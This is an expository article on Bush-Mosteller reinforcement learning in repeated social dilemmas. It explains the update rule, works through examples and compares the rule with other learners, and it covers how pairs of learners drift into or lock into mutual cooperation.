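# Bush-Mosteller learning in repeated social dilemmas, compared with learners that assign credit over time

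## Repeated social dilemmas and learning from payoffs

The Bush-Mosteller rule is a mathematical model of learning from reward and punishment. An agent chooses each action with some probability and adjusts the probabilities after every outcome. An action becomes more likely if its payoff exceeded the agent's standard, called its aspiration level, and less likely if the payoff fell short. The psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller devised the rule in the early 1950s to describe experiments on animals and people. Sociologists, economists and physicists later used it to study whether agents come to cooperate when they meet repeatedly in situations where each can gain at the others' expense. In many settings they do, although the rule does not allow them to think ahead.

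In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, yet each participant has some reason not to cooperate. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes's remark that this tension lies behind resource depletion, pollution and overpopulation.

### Greed, fear and three games

The smallest social dilemma has two players, each of whom cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives R, for reward. If both defect, each receives P, for punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, for temptation, and the cooperator receives S, for sucker.

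Izquierdo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if each player prefers every outcome in which the other cooperates to every outcome in which the other defects, yet still has a reason to defect. Greed is a reason when T is larger than R, because a player then gains by defecting against a cooperator. Fear is a reason when P is larger than S, because a player then loses by cooperating with a defector. These two motives distinguish the three games that most of the literature studies.

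| Game | Order of payoffs | Greed | Fear | Example (T, R, P, S) | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | yes | yes | 4, 3, 1, 0 | defect | defect |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | no | yes | 3, 4, 1, 0 | cooperate | defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | yes | no | 4, 3, 0, 1 | defect | cooperate |

In Stag Hunt and Chicken, the best move depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, a player should cooperate in Stag Hunt if that probability is above one half, and in Chicken if it is below one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns one point more on average whatever the probability. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1.

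The game's name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker about two suspects whom the police question separately. In one version, a suspect who confesses alone goes free, while the other gets five years. If both confess, each gets two years, and if both stay silent, each gets six months. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both confess and serve two years, though they would have served only six months if both had stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry gives a common reading of the game, as an illustration of a conflict between individual and group rationality.

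### What repetition changes

The argument for defection takes the other player's behaviour as given. That assumption can fail when the same two players meet again, because what one does now may affect what the other does next. It fails most sharply against a partner who uses grim trigger, the least forgiving form of reciprocity, and so cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after.

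Suppose that a player gives each round a weight w relative to the round before it, with w between 0 and 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out when cooperation pays against grim trigger in a game with T = 5. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0 the steps are these. A player who always cooperates earns

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

A player who defects now earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round:

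4 + w + w² + … = 4 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − w) shows that cooperation does at least as well as defection if 3 ≥ 4(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/3. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Defection gains one point in the current round and loses two points in every later round, and at w = 1/3 the gain and the weighted losses balance. The defector is ahead by 4.25 to 3.75 at w = 0.2, and the cooperator is ahead by 6 to 5 at w = 0.5.

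Tit-for-tat is a milder policy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, which had 15 and 63 entries, though it never outscored its opponent in any single match. Since it punishes a defection only once, a player can also exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, earning 4 in one round and 0 in the next. Over two rounds that yields 4, against 3 + 3w for steady cooperation, so alternating is no better than cooperating if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S). This threshold is again 1/3, but only because T − P and R − S are equal here. In Garrido-Merchán's game with T = 5, the threshold is 1/2 against grim trigger and 2/3 against tit-for-tat, since a short punishment deters less than an endless one.

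The weight w is the product δγ of two quantities that are easy to confuse. The continuation probability δ is the chance that another round takes place. It is a feature of the game, and an experimenter can set it by rolling a die after each round. The discount factor γ is the weight that a player gives to the next round's payoff if that round takes place, so it depends on the player. With δ = 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average, but an impatient player with γ = 0.3 has w = 0.27 and does better to defect. With δ = 0.5 the game lasts only two rounds on average, yet a player with γ = 0.9 has w = 0.45 and does better to cooperate. Garrido-Merchán points out that a standard game theory textbook uses δ for what reinforcement learning researchers call γ, and regards this as the most common confusion between the two fields.

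If both players know which round is the last, both should defect in it, because nobody can punish a defection afterward. Defecting in the second-to-last round then has no effect on what happens in the last, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimental subjects often cooperate anyway.

The folk theorem, a classic result on repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players in an open-ended game can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than the other could hold them down to. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, that minimum is 1. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone. Garrido-Merchán concludes that an observer learns almost nothing from knowing that a pair has reached *some* equilibrium. Whether the two end up with 3 each or 1 each depends on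 how their behaviour changes as they play.

### Calculation, selection and learning

Players can change their behaviour through calculation. They know the payoffs, form a view of their partner's strategy, add up the consequences of each plan and choose the best one. The 1/3 threshold applies to this sort of player, who must be able to imagine the rounds that would follow a defection before defecting.

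Behaviour can also change through selection. In a population where each member has a fixed strategy, those who earn more leave more offspring, so successful strategies spread even though no individual changes its own. Imitation has much the same effect among people, who copy neighbours or competitors that appear to be doing well. Both processes depend on differences between individuals, so if everybody plays the same way, neither can change behaviour until a mutation or an experiment introduces a different strategy.

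In Bush-Mosteller learning, an individual player tries an action, receives a payoff and becomes more or less likely to repeat that action. This requires neither a population nor a table of payoffs. In the version that Izquierdo and colleagues analyse, players use only their own past choices and payoffs, ignore those of their partner, and need not even know that they have a partner. Such a learner may settle into cooperating with someone it could safely exploit, because cooperation has been satisfactory so far. A calculating player with full information would exploit the partner.

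The sociologists Flache and Macy, who did much to bring the rule into the study of cooperation, connect the growing interest in learning with widespread criticism of rational calculation and natural selection as explanations of solidarity. Learning and selection are less distinct mathematically than conceptually, however. Izquierdo and colleagues note that the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin related a special case of the Bush-Mosteller model, with rewards but no punishments, to the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for the growth of strategies in a population. Roughly, the probabilities with which one learner chooses its actions correspond to the shares of different types in a population. The parallel fails when learners also receive punishments, as they usually do in studies of social dilemmas.

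### From the law of effect to repeated dilemmas

The idea behind the Bush-Mosteller rule is older than game theory. At the end of the nineteenth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike timed how long cats took to escape from boxes that opened when they worked a catch. From such experiments, Thorndike (1911) drew the "law of effect" in *Animal Intelligence*. Under this law, a response accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction becomes more likely when the same situation recurs, and one followed by discomfort becomes less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Thorndike defined a satisfying state by the animal's behavior, as one the animal does nothing to avoid.

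From the beginning, the law of effect was limited to consequences that closely follow an act. Thorndike asked the reader to picture four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds. A cat would learn to escape fastest in the one-second box, and would almost certainly never learn to escape from the five-hundred-second box. Punishment would have little or no effect on an act if it came ten or twenty seconds later.

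The law was also stated only in words. Suppes (1992), in *Estes' Statistical Learning Theory*, judges that earlier attempts at a quantitative theory had produced few testable predictions. He dates the change to a 1950 article by the psychologist William Estes, followed closely by two articles by Bush and Mosteller in 1951. Their approach was to model the probability of a response directly. In Bush and Mosteller (1953), *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, each kind of event has its own operator, a linear transformation that turns the old probabilities of two alternatives into new ones. They applied the model to verbal learning, dogs in avoidance training, rats in a simple T-shaped maze and people facing two options. *Stochastic models for learning* (Bush and Mosteller, 1955) turned this work into a general framework for data from experiments on animals and humans. They counted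 any systematic change in behaviour as learning, "whether or not the change is adaptive", in a passage that Suppes and Atkinson (1959) quote with approval in *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations, I. The Theory*.

Bush-Mosteller learning was applied to games almost at once. Merrill Flood, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, had helped to run the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in 1950. In *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, Flood (1952) used numerical values that Bush and Mosteller had estimated from rats to build an artificial player called the "stat-rat", and matched it against three people in zero-sum games. The people knew their opponent was a mathematical rat but did not know the payoffs. The stat-rat won 13 of 19 plays against one person, 20 of 25 against another and 10 of 20 against the third. Flood thought there were far too few trials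 to support a conclusion, and the games were not social dilemmas. A month later, in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, Flood (1952) imagined a better test, which would estimate the model's constants for a man and for a rat and use them to predict what each would win when the two played cooperatively in a game that was not zero-sum.

Suppes and Atkinson took up the programme with human pairs. They observed that game theory was meant to recommend behaviour and learning theory to predict it, and at first they saw their experiments as a contest between the two. They wanted to stay close to the conditions in which learning models had already succeeded, so they withheld the payoff table from their subjects. In some experiments they did not tell subjects that they were interacting with someone else. This limited what the results could show about people who understand the game they are playing, and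 Suppes and Atkinson acknowledged that problems arose as their experiments came closer to real games.

In their 1965 book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah reported experiments in which the same pairs played the game for hundreds of rounds. Average cooperation fell at first, as if early attempts to cooperate had been disappointing, and later recovered. The average was misleading because few pairs were close to it, and most had locked into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

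A quarter of a century later, the sociologist Michael Macy used the Bush-Mosteller model to show how such a split could arise without foresight. He applied the model to collective action in "Learning Theory and the Logic of Critical Mass" (1990) and to exchange between two people in "Learning to Cooperate" (1991). In the two-player case, the agents drift between cooperation and defection until, by chance, they cooperate together often enough for both to form the habit. Macy called this stochastic collusion.

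Macy's agents react only to the payoff they have just received, as Thorndike's cat reacts to a door that opens at once. They never compare one point today with two points in every later round. Other learning rules, the best known being Q-learning, add to each payoff an estimate of what will follow from it, so a learner using them can in principle connect a defection now with the retaliation it provokes later.

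## How the Bush-Mosteller rule changes behaviour after a payoff

A Bush-Mosteller learner in a social dilemma carries only its probability of cooperating from one round to the next. In each round it cooperates with that probability, receives a payoff and then revises the probability. Macy and Flache simulated the version below, and Izquierdo and colleagues later analysed it mathematically.

The learner first converts its payoff into a stimulus, s, by comparing the payoff with its aspiration level, A:

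s = (payoff − A) / (largest possible gap between a payoff and A)

The stimulus s is the payoff minus the aspiration level A, divided by the largest of |T − A|, |R − A|, |P − A| and |S − A|. This division keeps s between −1 and 1. The stimulus is positive when the payoff exceeds A and negative when it falls short.

The learner then adjusts the probability p of the action it has just taken, whether it cooperated or defected:

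- if s is zero or positive, p becomes p + (1 − p)·l·s
- if s is negative, p becomes p + p·l·s

Here l is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The probability of the other action is set so that the two add up to one.

Because of the factor (1 − p), a satisfying payoff raises p by a fraction l·s of its distance to 1. Because of the factor p, a disappointing payoff lowers p by a fraction l·|s| of its current value. The probability therefore stays between 0 and 1. Since l is below 1, a player that starts between those limits can come arbitrarily close to always cooperating but never reach it.

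### The four outcomes of one round

Suppose a player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, the aspiration level is 2 and the learning rate is 0.5. The largest possible gap between a payoff and the aspiration level is 2, so dividing each payoff's gap by 2 gives stimuli of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

| Own move | Partner's move | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of own move | New probability of cooperating |
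|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 | 0.625 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | −1 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| defect | cooperate | 4 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| defect | defect | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.625 |

Mutual defection makes the player more cooperative, by exactly as much as mutual cooperation does. Defecting gave a disappointing payoff, and in a game with two actions the player can move away from defecting only by cooperating more. Exploiting a cooperator likewise makes the player more likely to defect, because defecting succeeded. Being exploited has the same effect, since it weakens the habit of cooperating.

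This symmetry holds from any starting point when A is 2, because R and P are then equally far from the aspiration level, as are T and S. If the two players make the same move, each player's probability of cooperating moves a quarter of the way to 1. If they make different moves, it halves. With these numbers, the change depends only on whether the moves matched, even though neither player sees the other's move. Both players make the same adjustment in every round, so two learners who start with equal probabilities keep them equal.

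At a cooperation probability of 0.9, a match raises the probability by only 0.025, while a mismatch lowers it by 0.45. After a mismatch, the player needs six matches in a row to get back above 0.9.

A game with more than two actions needs an extra rule for the actions the player did not take. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, raise or lower the probabilities of those actions in proportion to their current values. Suppose a player chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, takes the first, and the rule then halves its probability. The other two actions split the lost 0.25 in the ratio 3 to 2, so the new probabilities are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30.

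Even with only two actions, behaviour depends on how the rule treats the action not taken. Axelrod, an open-source Python library for running Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, includes a player called Bush Mosteller that keeps separate weights for cooperating and defecting. It updates only the weight of the move it made, and its chance of cooperating next is the cooperation weight divided by the sum of the two weights. With the settings above and both weights at 0.5, mutual cooperation raises that chance to 0.625/1.125, or about 0.56, compared with 0.625 under the standard rule. During a long run of mutual cooperation, the cooperation weight approaches 1 but the defection weight stays at 0.5, so the chance of cooperating cannot pass two thirds. Under the standard rule it would approach 1, so results for the library's player do not carry over to the model in the research literature.

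### What the learner ignores

The only information the learner needs about the game is the largest possible gap in the stimulus formula, which depends on the payoff table. Flood's artificial player of 1952 was similarly given only the number of moves available to it and an upper bound on its winnings, and it learned everything else from its own choices and payoffs.

The learner ignores its partner's payoff, so the rule cannot represent guilt, envy or a preference for fairness. The learner also does not predict its partner's moves. Pangallo and colleagues contrast this with fictitious play, in which a player counts its opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply to those counts.

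The learner also has no state, so its next move cannot depend on the situation it is in. Tit-for-tat needs a state with two values, one for when the partner has just cooperated and one for when the partner has just defected. A Bush-Mosteller learner uses the same probability of cooperating in every situation. In the example above, a learner that has just been exploited by a defector and one that has just exploited a cooperator both cooperate next with probability 0.25, and nothing in the model allows them to behave differently afterward.

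That probability is also all the learner remembers. The learner keeps no record of how many rounds have passed, how often it has tried each move or what each move has earned on average. The order of outcomes still affects the probability, because recent outcomes weigh more heavily than old ones. Starting from 0.5, a match followed by a mismatch gives 0.3125, while a mismatch followed by a match gives 0.4375. Two learners with the same probability have the same prospects, even if their histories differ.

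Many economists who study aspiration-based learning build in inertia, a bias toward repeating the latest action whatever it earned. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that the rule above has no such bias, so theorems that depend on inertia do not apply. The rule also assumes that a player learns about single moves, though in principle it could adjust the probabilities of whole strategies, such as tit-for-tat. Izquierdo and colleagues credit the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth with showing that most learning models of the kind used in experiments had failed to predict that people learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because the models allowed learning only over single moves.

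### What Bush and Mosteller were modelling

Aspiration levels and payoff tables are not part of the original theory. For two alternatives, the operator that Bush and Mosteller attached to each kind of event, such as a rat finding food, has the form

new p = αp + (1 − α)λ

where α is the slope and λ the limit point, the value that p would approach if the same event kept happening. The rule for social dilemmas is a special case. Its slope is 1 − l·|s|, and its limit point is 1 after a satisfying payoff and 0 after a disappointing one. The stimulus formula is a way of calculating the slope from a payoff, where Bush and Mosteller estimated it from data.

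Much of their 1953 paper concerns that estimation, for which they found no general solution. One special case they could handle was a pair of operators that commute, so that the order of two events makes no difference. Operators commute only if they share a limit point or one of them changes nothing. The operators in the dilemma meet neither condition, so a match and a mismatch gave different results in different orders.

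Bush and Mosteller aimed to describe how behaviour changes from trial to trial, whereas earlier theorists had mostly looked for equations that fitted the average learning curve. Ashby, Crossley and Inglis (2023), in *Mathematical Models of Human Learning*, place Bush and Mosteller's 1951 article among the first models in psychology of the process that produces the curve. They add that it inspired the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972. In that model, now a standard account of conditioning, an animal learns in proportion to the difference between what happened and what it expected.

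For Bush and Mosteller, learning did not have to be adaptive or end in uniform behaviour. In the passage that Suppes and Atkinson quote, learning is complete once certain kinds of stability appear, "not necessarily stereotypy". A person who settles into choosing one option three quarters of the time has finished learning in this sense.

That example comes from a real prediction. Butler (1961), in *Psychology and Mathematics*, describes a task with two responses, of which one is correct on 75% of trials and the other on the remaining 25%. Suppose that each trial moves the probability p of choosing the first response by a fraction θ of the distance to 1 when that response was correct, and by the same fraction of the distance to 0 when it was not. The average change is then

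0.75·θ(1 − p) − 0.25·θp = θ(0.75 − p)

which is zero at p = 0.75. Butler derives the prediction from the theory of Estes, whose equations have the same form here, and reports that people did end up near 75%. They were right on about 62.5% of trials as a result. Always giving the more frequent answer would have made them right on 75%.

Flood hoped to estimate the theory's constants for a man and for a rat, and thought of them as properties of the organism, like mass or hardness. The learning rate of 0.5 in the example above is instead a value that modellers chose for a simulation, so results that depend on it need a separate argument about how fast people or animals actually learn.

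### Fast learning and win-stay, lose-shift

A single update depends on l and s only through their product. As l·|s| approaches 1, the learner becomes almost certain to repeat an action that satisfied it and to abandon one that did not. In the limit, this is the deterministic strategy win-stay, lose-shift.

With an aspiration level of 2, payoffs of 4 and 3 count as wins, and 1 and 0 as losses. Two players who both follow win-stay, lose-shift keep cooperating once they start. If one defects by mistake, it earns 4 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. The strategy does badly against a partner who always defects. It keeps returning to cooperation, so its payoff alternates between 0 and 1, an average of half a point, while steady defection would earn 1.

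A learning rate close to 1 does not quite produce this behaviour in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, because payoffs of 3 and 1 give stimuli of only half strength. At l = 0.99, a player with p = 0.5 who cooperates and gets 0 will defect in the next round with probability 0.995. If both players then defect, the payoff of 1 lowers that player's probability of defecting only to about 0.50, so the player defects again about half the time.

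Many later models use a stimulus without this limitation:

s = tanh(β(payoff − A))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is almost straight near zero and flattens at both ends. The sensitivity β determines how soon it flattens. Because β also controls how much one payoff changes behaviour, these models usually omit a separate learning rate. With A = 2 and β = 0.25, a player whose probability of cooperating starts at 0.5 moves to 0.62 after mutual cooperation or mutual defection and to 0.27 after a one-sided outcome, close to the 0.625 and 0.25 of the older formula. With β = 3, every payoff in the game gives a stimulus above 0.99 or below −0.99, so the rule is practically win-stay, lose-shift.

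The tanh form doesn't require knowing the largest possible gap, but its behaviour depends on the units of payment. Multiplying every payoff and the aspiration level by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, which can turn a cautious learner into one that switches actions after a single bad round. The same rescaling changes nothing under the older formula.

By the end of 1952, Flood had proposed a model in which an organism always repeats a rewarded choice, and chooses according to gradually learned probabilities only after a trial without a reward. This strict version could not be used to analyse data, because a single switch after a reward, even one recorded by mistake, would make the whole record impossible under the model. Flood therefore added a small probability of switching after a reward. He suspected that some of these switches were not errors, because organisms keep checking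 whether their surroundings have changed.

### Learning that slows with success

Under the Bush-Mosteller rule, a payoff changes a player's probability of choosing an action by the same amount in the thousandth round as in the first, if the probability before the payoff is the same. In the 1990s, Roth and Erev proposed a rule without this property. Their player keeps a score for each action, adds each payoff to the score of the action that earned it, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their scores.

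Let Q be the sum of the scores and x the amount that the player adds to one of them. The probability of that action rises from p by

(1 − p) · x/(Q + x)

This is the Bush-Mosteller formula for a satisfying payoff, with x/(Q + x) in place of l·s. But Q grows with each success, so the same payoff changes an experienced player's choice probabilities less and less. If scores can also fall, as they do when the player adds stimuli instead of raw payoffs, each disappointment shrinks Q and makes the next change larger. Flache and Macy named this pattern, in which learning weakens with success and strengthens with failure, the power law of learning.

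The effects on cooperation are opposite for a Bush-Mosteller learner with the settings used above and a player that adds the same stimuli to two scores. Both scores start at 0.75, which makes the two learners' first steps equal.

| Rounds of mutual cooperation so far | Probability of cooperating, Bush-Mosteller | Probability of cooperating, running scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
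| 2 | 0.719 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.885 |

After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, two Bush-Mosteller learners have a 94% chance of cooperating again, compared with 78% for two players with running scores. Players with running scores learn more slowly, which makes a cooperative habit harder to form, because a chance run of good rounds has to last longer before it sustains itself. Slower learning also makes the habit harder to break once it has formed. If one player defects in the eleventh round, the other's probability of cooperating falls from 0.972 to 0.486 under the Bush-Mosteller rule, but only from 0.885 to 0.864 with running scores.

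Flache and Macy (2002) combined the two rules as special cases of one general reinforcement learning model and simulated it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. They found that both rules predict stochastic collusion, Macy's idea that players can escape by chance into lasting mutual cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues add that the general model has the same two kinds of equilibrium as the Bush-Mosteller rule. Cooperation is therefore possible without a constant learning rate, though a constant rate affects how soon cooperation starts and how well it survives a defection.

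Pangallo and colleagues compared learning rules across thousands of random games. They used the Bush-Mosteller rule rather than Roth and Erev's because Roth and Erev's is a special case of experience-weighted attraction, a broader rule already in their comparison that can also take account of what untried moves would have earned. The Bush-Mosteller rule differed most from the others.

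## Where two Bush-Mosteller learners end up

Two Bush-Mosteller learners who play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2 usually pass through two phases. At first, each cooperates a little over a third of the time. Then a chance run of matching moves leads them into mutual cooperation, which can last indefinitely. The learning rate, l, largely determines how long the first phase lasts. At l = 0.5 it usually ends within a few hundred rounds, while at l = 1/16 most pairs are still in it after two million. Occasional mistakes can return a pair to the first phase.

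### The self-correcting equilibrium

With these numbers, a round in which the players make the same move raises each player's probability of cooperating, p, by (1 − p)·l/2. A round in which they make different moves lowers it by p·l. If both players cooperate with probability p, their moves match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The average change in p over one round is therefore

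[p² + (1 − p)²]·(1 − p)·l/2 − 2p(1 − p)·p·l

which simplifies to

l·(1 − p)·[0.5(1 − p)² − 1.5p²].

As long as p is below 1, the sign of this expression depends on the square bracket. The bracket is zero when (1 − p)² = 3p². Taking square roots gives 1 − p = √3·p, so p = 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37. On average, p rises when it is below that value and falls when it is above it. With l = 0.5, the expected change is +0.10 at p = 0.2 and −0.09 at p = 0.6. The value 0.37 is the self-correcting equilibrium, a level of cooperation at which the expected change is zero and to which the learners return after a disturbance.

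The calculation assumes that both players have the same p, but players who start with different values soon converge. A match reduces the gap between their probabilities by a fraction l/2, and a mismatch reduces it by a fraction l. At l = 0.5, a gap of 0.8 shrinks to less than 0.05 within ten rounds, whatever the players do.

At the equilibrium, both players cooperate in 13% of rounds and both defect in 40%, exactly three times as often. In the remaining 46%, one exploits the other. Each earns 1 + 2p on average, or about 1.73, which is more than the 1 from permanent mutual defection but less than the 3 from permanent mutual cooperation, and also below their aspiration level. The players keep changing their behaviour after every round, but their average behaviour stays the same.

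Flache and Macy defined this equilibrium as a point where the expected change is zero and both satisfying and disappointing payoffs remain possible. Izquierdo and colleagues found that this definition also admits points from which players move away after a small disturbance, as happens in Stag Hunt at a lower aspiration level. They therefore also required that nearby paths of average change lead back to the point. The equilibrium at 0.37 meets both the original definition and the added requirement.

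### The self-reinforcing equilibrium

The expression for the average change is also zero at p = 1, but for a different reason. If both players are certain to cooperate, each earns 3 in every round. Since 3 exceeds the aspiration level, the rule reinforces cooperation, but its probability is already 1 and can't rise. This is a self-reinforcing equilibrium, a pair of fixed actions whose outcome satisfies both players. Mutual cooperation is the only one in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game with an aspiration level of 2, because mutual defection gives each player 1 and a one-sided outcome gives the exploited player 0.

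Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of a single round, because either player could earn 4 by defecting. But a learner finds out an action's payoff only by taking that action, so a player who always cooperates never receives the 4. It also has no reason to try defecting, because the 3 it receives meets its aspiration level. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player could gain by switching alone. Yet two learners with an aspiration level of 2 do not stay there, because each receives only 1.

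### Escape through a chance run

The two equilibria are far apart, and the average change is always toward the lower one. Players can move from the lower to the higher only by luck, a process Macy called stochastic collusion.

Suppose l = 0.5 and both players are at the self-correcting equilibrium. If their moves happen to match, each player's probability of cooperating rises to 0.52, and a second match raises it to 0.64. After a few more matches, both players cooperate most of the time, so their moves are likely to keep matching.

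| Matches in a row | Probability of cooperating | Chance that the next round matches | Chance of a run this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 54% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 54% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 61% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 68% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 74% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 80% | 4.5% |
| 7 | 0.92 | 85% | 3.6% |

At first, when the players make the same move, they usually both defect, because defection is the more likely move at p = 0.37. Both are then disappointed, which raises p. Once p is above one half, matching moves are more likely to be mutual cooperation, and p rises mainly because the players are satisfied.

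Most runs end early. A mismatch halves both probabilities, so a pair that had climbed to 0.64 falls to 0.32. But about half of the runs that reach seven matches never end. A pair at the self-correcting equilibrium has a little under a 2% chance of starting an endless run immediately, and it gets another chance after each run that ends.

The players' behaviour becomes coordinated without communication or shared goals because they respond to the same events in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes a related effect among learning algorithms whose errors are correlated. The algorithms often cooperate together and defect together in random cycles. The effect disappears if the designers build in careful exploration or make the algorithms model what other actions would have earned. A Bush-Mosteller learner does neither, which is also why it can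 stay satisfied with a payoff of 3 when 4 is available.

### How often pairs lock in

Macy and Flache simulated each of the three classic dilemmas 1,000 times with an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. The proportion of runs that locked into mutual cooperation within 250 rounds was 0.66 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.96 in Chicken and 1.0 in Stag Hunt.

The order follows from how each outcome changes p. The next table shows these changes, using the payoffs given earlier for each game. A rise is given as a fraction of the distance from p to 1, and a fall as a fraction of p.

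| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | rises by 1/4 | rises by 1/4 | rises by 1/2 |
| Both defect | rises by 1/4 | rises by 1/2 | rises by 1/4 |
| Player is exploited | falls by 1/2 | falls by 1/4 | falls by 1/2 |
| Player exploits partner | falls by 1/2 | falls by 1/2 | falls by 1/4 |
| Self-correcting equilibrium | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Locked in within 250 rounds | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

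In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is the best outcome, so each round of it moves both players' probability of cooperating, p, halfway to 1. Two players who start at p = 0.5 have an 8% chance of cooperating in every round from the first onward, compared with 0.8% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, mutual cooperation is no more rewarding than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection is the worst outcome and pushes both players away from defecting twice as strongly. Being exploited is also punished less. Players in Stag Hunt and Chicken therefore cooperate more often than in the Prisoner's Dilemma before a lucky run of mutual cooperation begins. At p = 0.5, a round of mutual cooperation is almost twice as likely as at p = 0.37.

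### Certain to cooperate, but never quite there

Izquierdo and colleagues began their 2008 replication with a lock-in rate of 1.0 that puzzled them. Strictly speaking, no pair ever locks in, because p never quite reaches 1 and some chance of a defection remains after any finite number of rounds. If a simulated pair reaches exactly p = 1, the simulation must have departed from the model, perhaps because the computer rounded a number very near 1.

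A pair can begin to cooperate and never stop, even though either player could defect in any round. Each time both cooperate, the risk of a defection in the next round shrinks, and it shrinks so quickly that the risks add up to a finite total over infinitely many rounds. Suppose both players cooperate with probability p = 0.9 and have a learning rate of l = 0.5. The chance that both cooperate is 0.9² in the first round, 0.925² in the second and 0.944² in the third, since each success closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1. The product of these chances over all rounds is about 0.44, which is the probability Izquierdo and colleagues report that two such players will cooperate in every round from then on.

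The probability falls sharply at lower learning rates. The same calculation gives 19% at l = 0.25 and about 0.14% at l = 1/16, because slower learners spend many more rounds in which a defection is still fairly likely.

### Why the average move and the usual move disagree

Near full cooperation, the most likely change in p is upward and the expected change is downward. At p = 0.9 and l = 0.5, the players' moves match with probability 0.82, and p then rises by 0.025. They differ with probability 0.18, and p then falls by 0.45. The average change is

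0.82 × 0.025 − 0.18 × 0.45 ≈ −0.06.

The conflict remains as p approaches 1. Let d be the small distance between p and 1. A match is almost certain and raises p by d·l/2. A mismatch has a probability of about 2d and lowers p by almost l, so the expected loss is about 2d·l. This is about four times the expected gain however small d becomes, so the expected change in p is negative even though the most likely change is a small increase.

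Yet players near full cooperation often stay there. As long as both keep cooperating, the chance of a mismatch is about 2d in the first round, 2d(1 − l/2) in the second, and so on, and these chances add up to 4d/l. At d = 0.1 and l = 0.5 the sum is 0.8, low enough for a substantial share of pairs to avoid a mismatch altogether. The average is misleading because it combines the many pairs that keep rising with the few that have just collapsed.

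Izquierdo's (2008) thesis, *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, helps to show that two effects pull the average down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who happens to defect on a cooperator earns 4 and becomes more likely to defect again, while the partner earns 0 and becomes less likely to cooperate. At an aspiration level of 2, these effects are equal. In Stag Hunt, the defector earns only 3, less than the 4 for mutual cooperation, but 3 still exceeds the aspiration level and so reinforces defecting. The harm to the partner exactly cancels the expected gain from mutual cooperation, so the defector's success makes the expected change near full cooperation negative. Izquierdo concludes more generally that an outcome's stability depends on how a lone deviation affects both the deviator and the other player.

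When a learning rule's steps shrink with experience, the average change is generally a good guide to where the learners finish, because the randomness fades along with the steps. A Bush-Mosteller learner's steps do not shrink in this way. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) proved in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* that its final behaviour can therefore be quite different from what the average change predicts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma here, the average change leads every pair that is not already at full cooperation to a cooperation probability of 0.37, but no pair stays there in the end.

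### What the theorems guarantee

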